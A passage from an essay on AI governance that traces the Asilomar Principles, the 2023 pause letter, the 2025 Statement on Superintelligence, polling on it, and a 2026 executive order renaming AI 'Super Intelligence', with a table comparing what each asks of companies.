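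Company leaders have not followed the tobacco pattern so far, at least in public. In 2018 Baum counted Zuckerberg among the corporate sceptics. By late 2026 Zuckerberg's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, was warning that superintelligence was coming soon and that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of unconstrained recursive self-improvement. Baum had also noted that companies might express concern to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise their love of nature.

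### From principles to a prohibition

People later used the Asilomar Principles to support requests of very different strength. In 2023 California's legislature adopted a resolution that reproduces all 23 principles, and AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023) summarises it as supporting them as guiding values. Such a resolution expresses an opinion and doesn't oblige companies to do anything.

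In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter quoting principle 20, which called for care and resources in proportion to the change advanced AI could bring. The institute wrote that this level of planning was not happening, and asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. The pause was one opinion of how much care the principle required, and someone could accept the principle but reject the pause. The leading companies continued to train stronger models.

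The institute went further on 22 October 2025 with its Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which is a single sentence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met:

- Scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably".
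- The public strongly supports it.

The lack of consensus, which in 2017 had been a reason not to assume limits to what AI could do, became a reason in 2025 not to build superintelligence. Under the AAAI panel's approach, people who feared superintelligence had to show that it was likely enough to deserve attention. The Statement would instead require builders to persuade both scientists and the public before they started.

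Such a short text leaves the hardest questions open. It doesn't specify who would judge whether scientists agree, how much support is "strong", or when ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence. The pause letter at least named GPT-4 as a point of comparison. A company could honestly claim that it was only making its chatbot somewhat better, and it might not know in advance which improvement would lead to superintelligence.

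The vagueness probably helped to attract signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* calls the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. More than 106,000 people have now signed. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by thezvi, quotes an introduction that says the Statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Alexander had used the same phrase for what the Asilomar conference achieved among researchers. One signatory wrote in Asia Times that what was once science fiction had become "a concrete engineering goal for the coming decade".

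### Whether the wording changes support

The institute also published a poll of American adults, whose results Greg Colbourn quoted in a comment on plex's forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development". The blogger thezvi reports this as 64% agreement with the Statement, which is slightly inaccurate because the poll asked about proof of safety, while the Statement also requires agreement among scientists and public support.

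The wording may also have affected the 5%. "Fast, unregulated development" is how a critic would describe the status quo. More people might have chosen "letting companies continue their research", and fewer might have supported a delay if the question had mentioned new medicines. To measure such effects, pollsters would have to give different descriptions of superintelligence to randomly chosen groups and then ask all of them about the same policy.

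The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi and by Trippenbach and colleagues come closest to testing whether describing superintelligence differently changes how many people want to ban it, fund research on it or leave it alone. They compared people's reactions to different messages about AI, but their results are mainly about what worries people and don't test this directly. Surveys of AI researchers give some reason to expect that wording would matter, because changing "tasks" to "occupations" moved the forecast by decades.

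### "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers everything that federal law already counted as artificial intelligence. This includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. The definition therefore covers a program that recommends films, and would also cover AlphaGo, which could only play Go.

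The official reason for the new name is that AI can now do far more than people imagined when they coined the old one. "It's not artificial, it's super," Trump said in December, though he added that it might sometimes be "too super" and that people had to be a little careful. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name?* that the order left existing legal definitions alone for now. It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

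The same day, technology executives signed a separate accord with the White House. *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026) describes it as a voluntary framework for self-regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. In the Future of Life Institute's poll a year earlier, three-quarters of American adults had wanted strong regulation, more like the oversight of medicines than industry self-regulation.

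*America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a White House website, pairs the new name with a goal: "America is in a race for Super Intelligence. We intend to win it." The website says that whoever builds the largest "SI ecosystem" will gain economic and security benefits, and the aim is for the United States to get them. By contrast, Principle 23 had said that superintelligence should be developed "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization".

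The documents make very different demands on a company that is about to train a stronger model.

| Document | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| AAAI panel, 2009 | Nothing new |
| White House report, 2016 | Give some thought to long-term questions |
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Avoid cutting corners, and strictly control any AI designed to improve itself rapidly |
| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop for at least six months if the model would be more powerful than GPT-4 |
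| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Stop if the model would be superintelligent, until scientists and the public agree |
| Executive order, 2026 | Nothing, because it applies to federal agencies |
| White House accord, 2026 | Whatever the company has volunteered to do |

Agencies have mostly complied with the order, though not consistently. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a project on Super Intelligence and then uses "AI" four times. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep the old term.

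The confusion matters more for anyone who wants a law. In the first week of December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Such a ban would cover machines that nobody has yet built if it used the Statement's definition, but software that recommends films if it used the executive order's. Congressman Ted Lieu said that from next year Congress would use the new term only for a frontier model that had reached, or was close to, "the high bar of super intelligence". Congress would then have to define that threshold.
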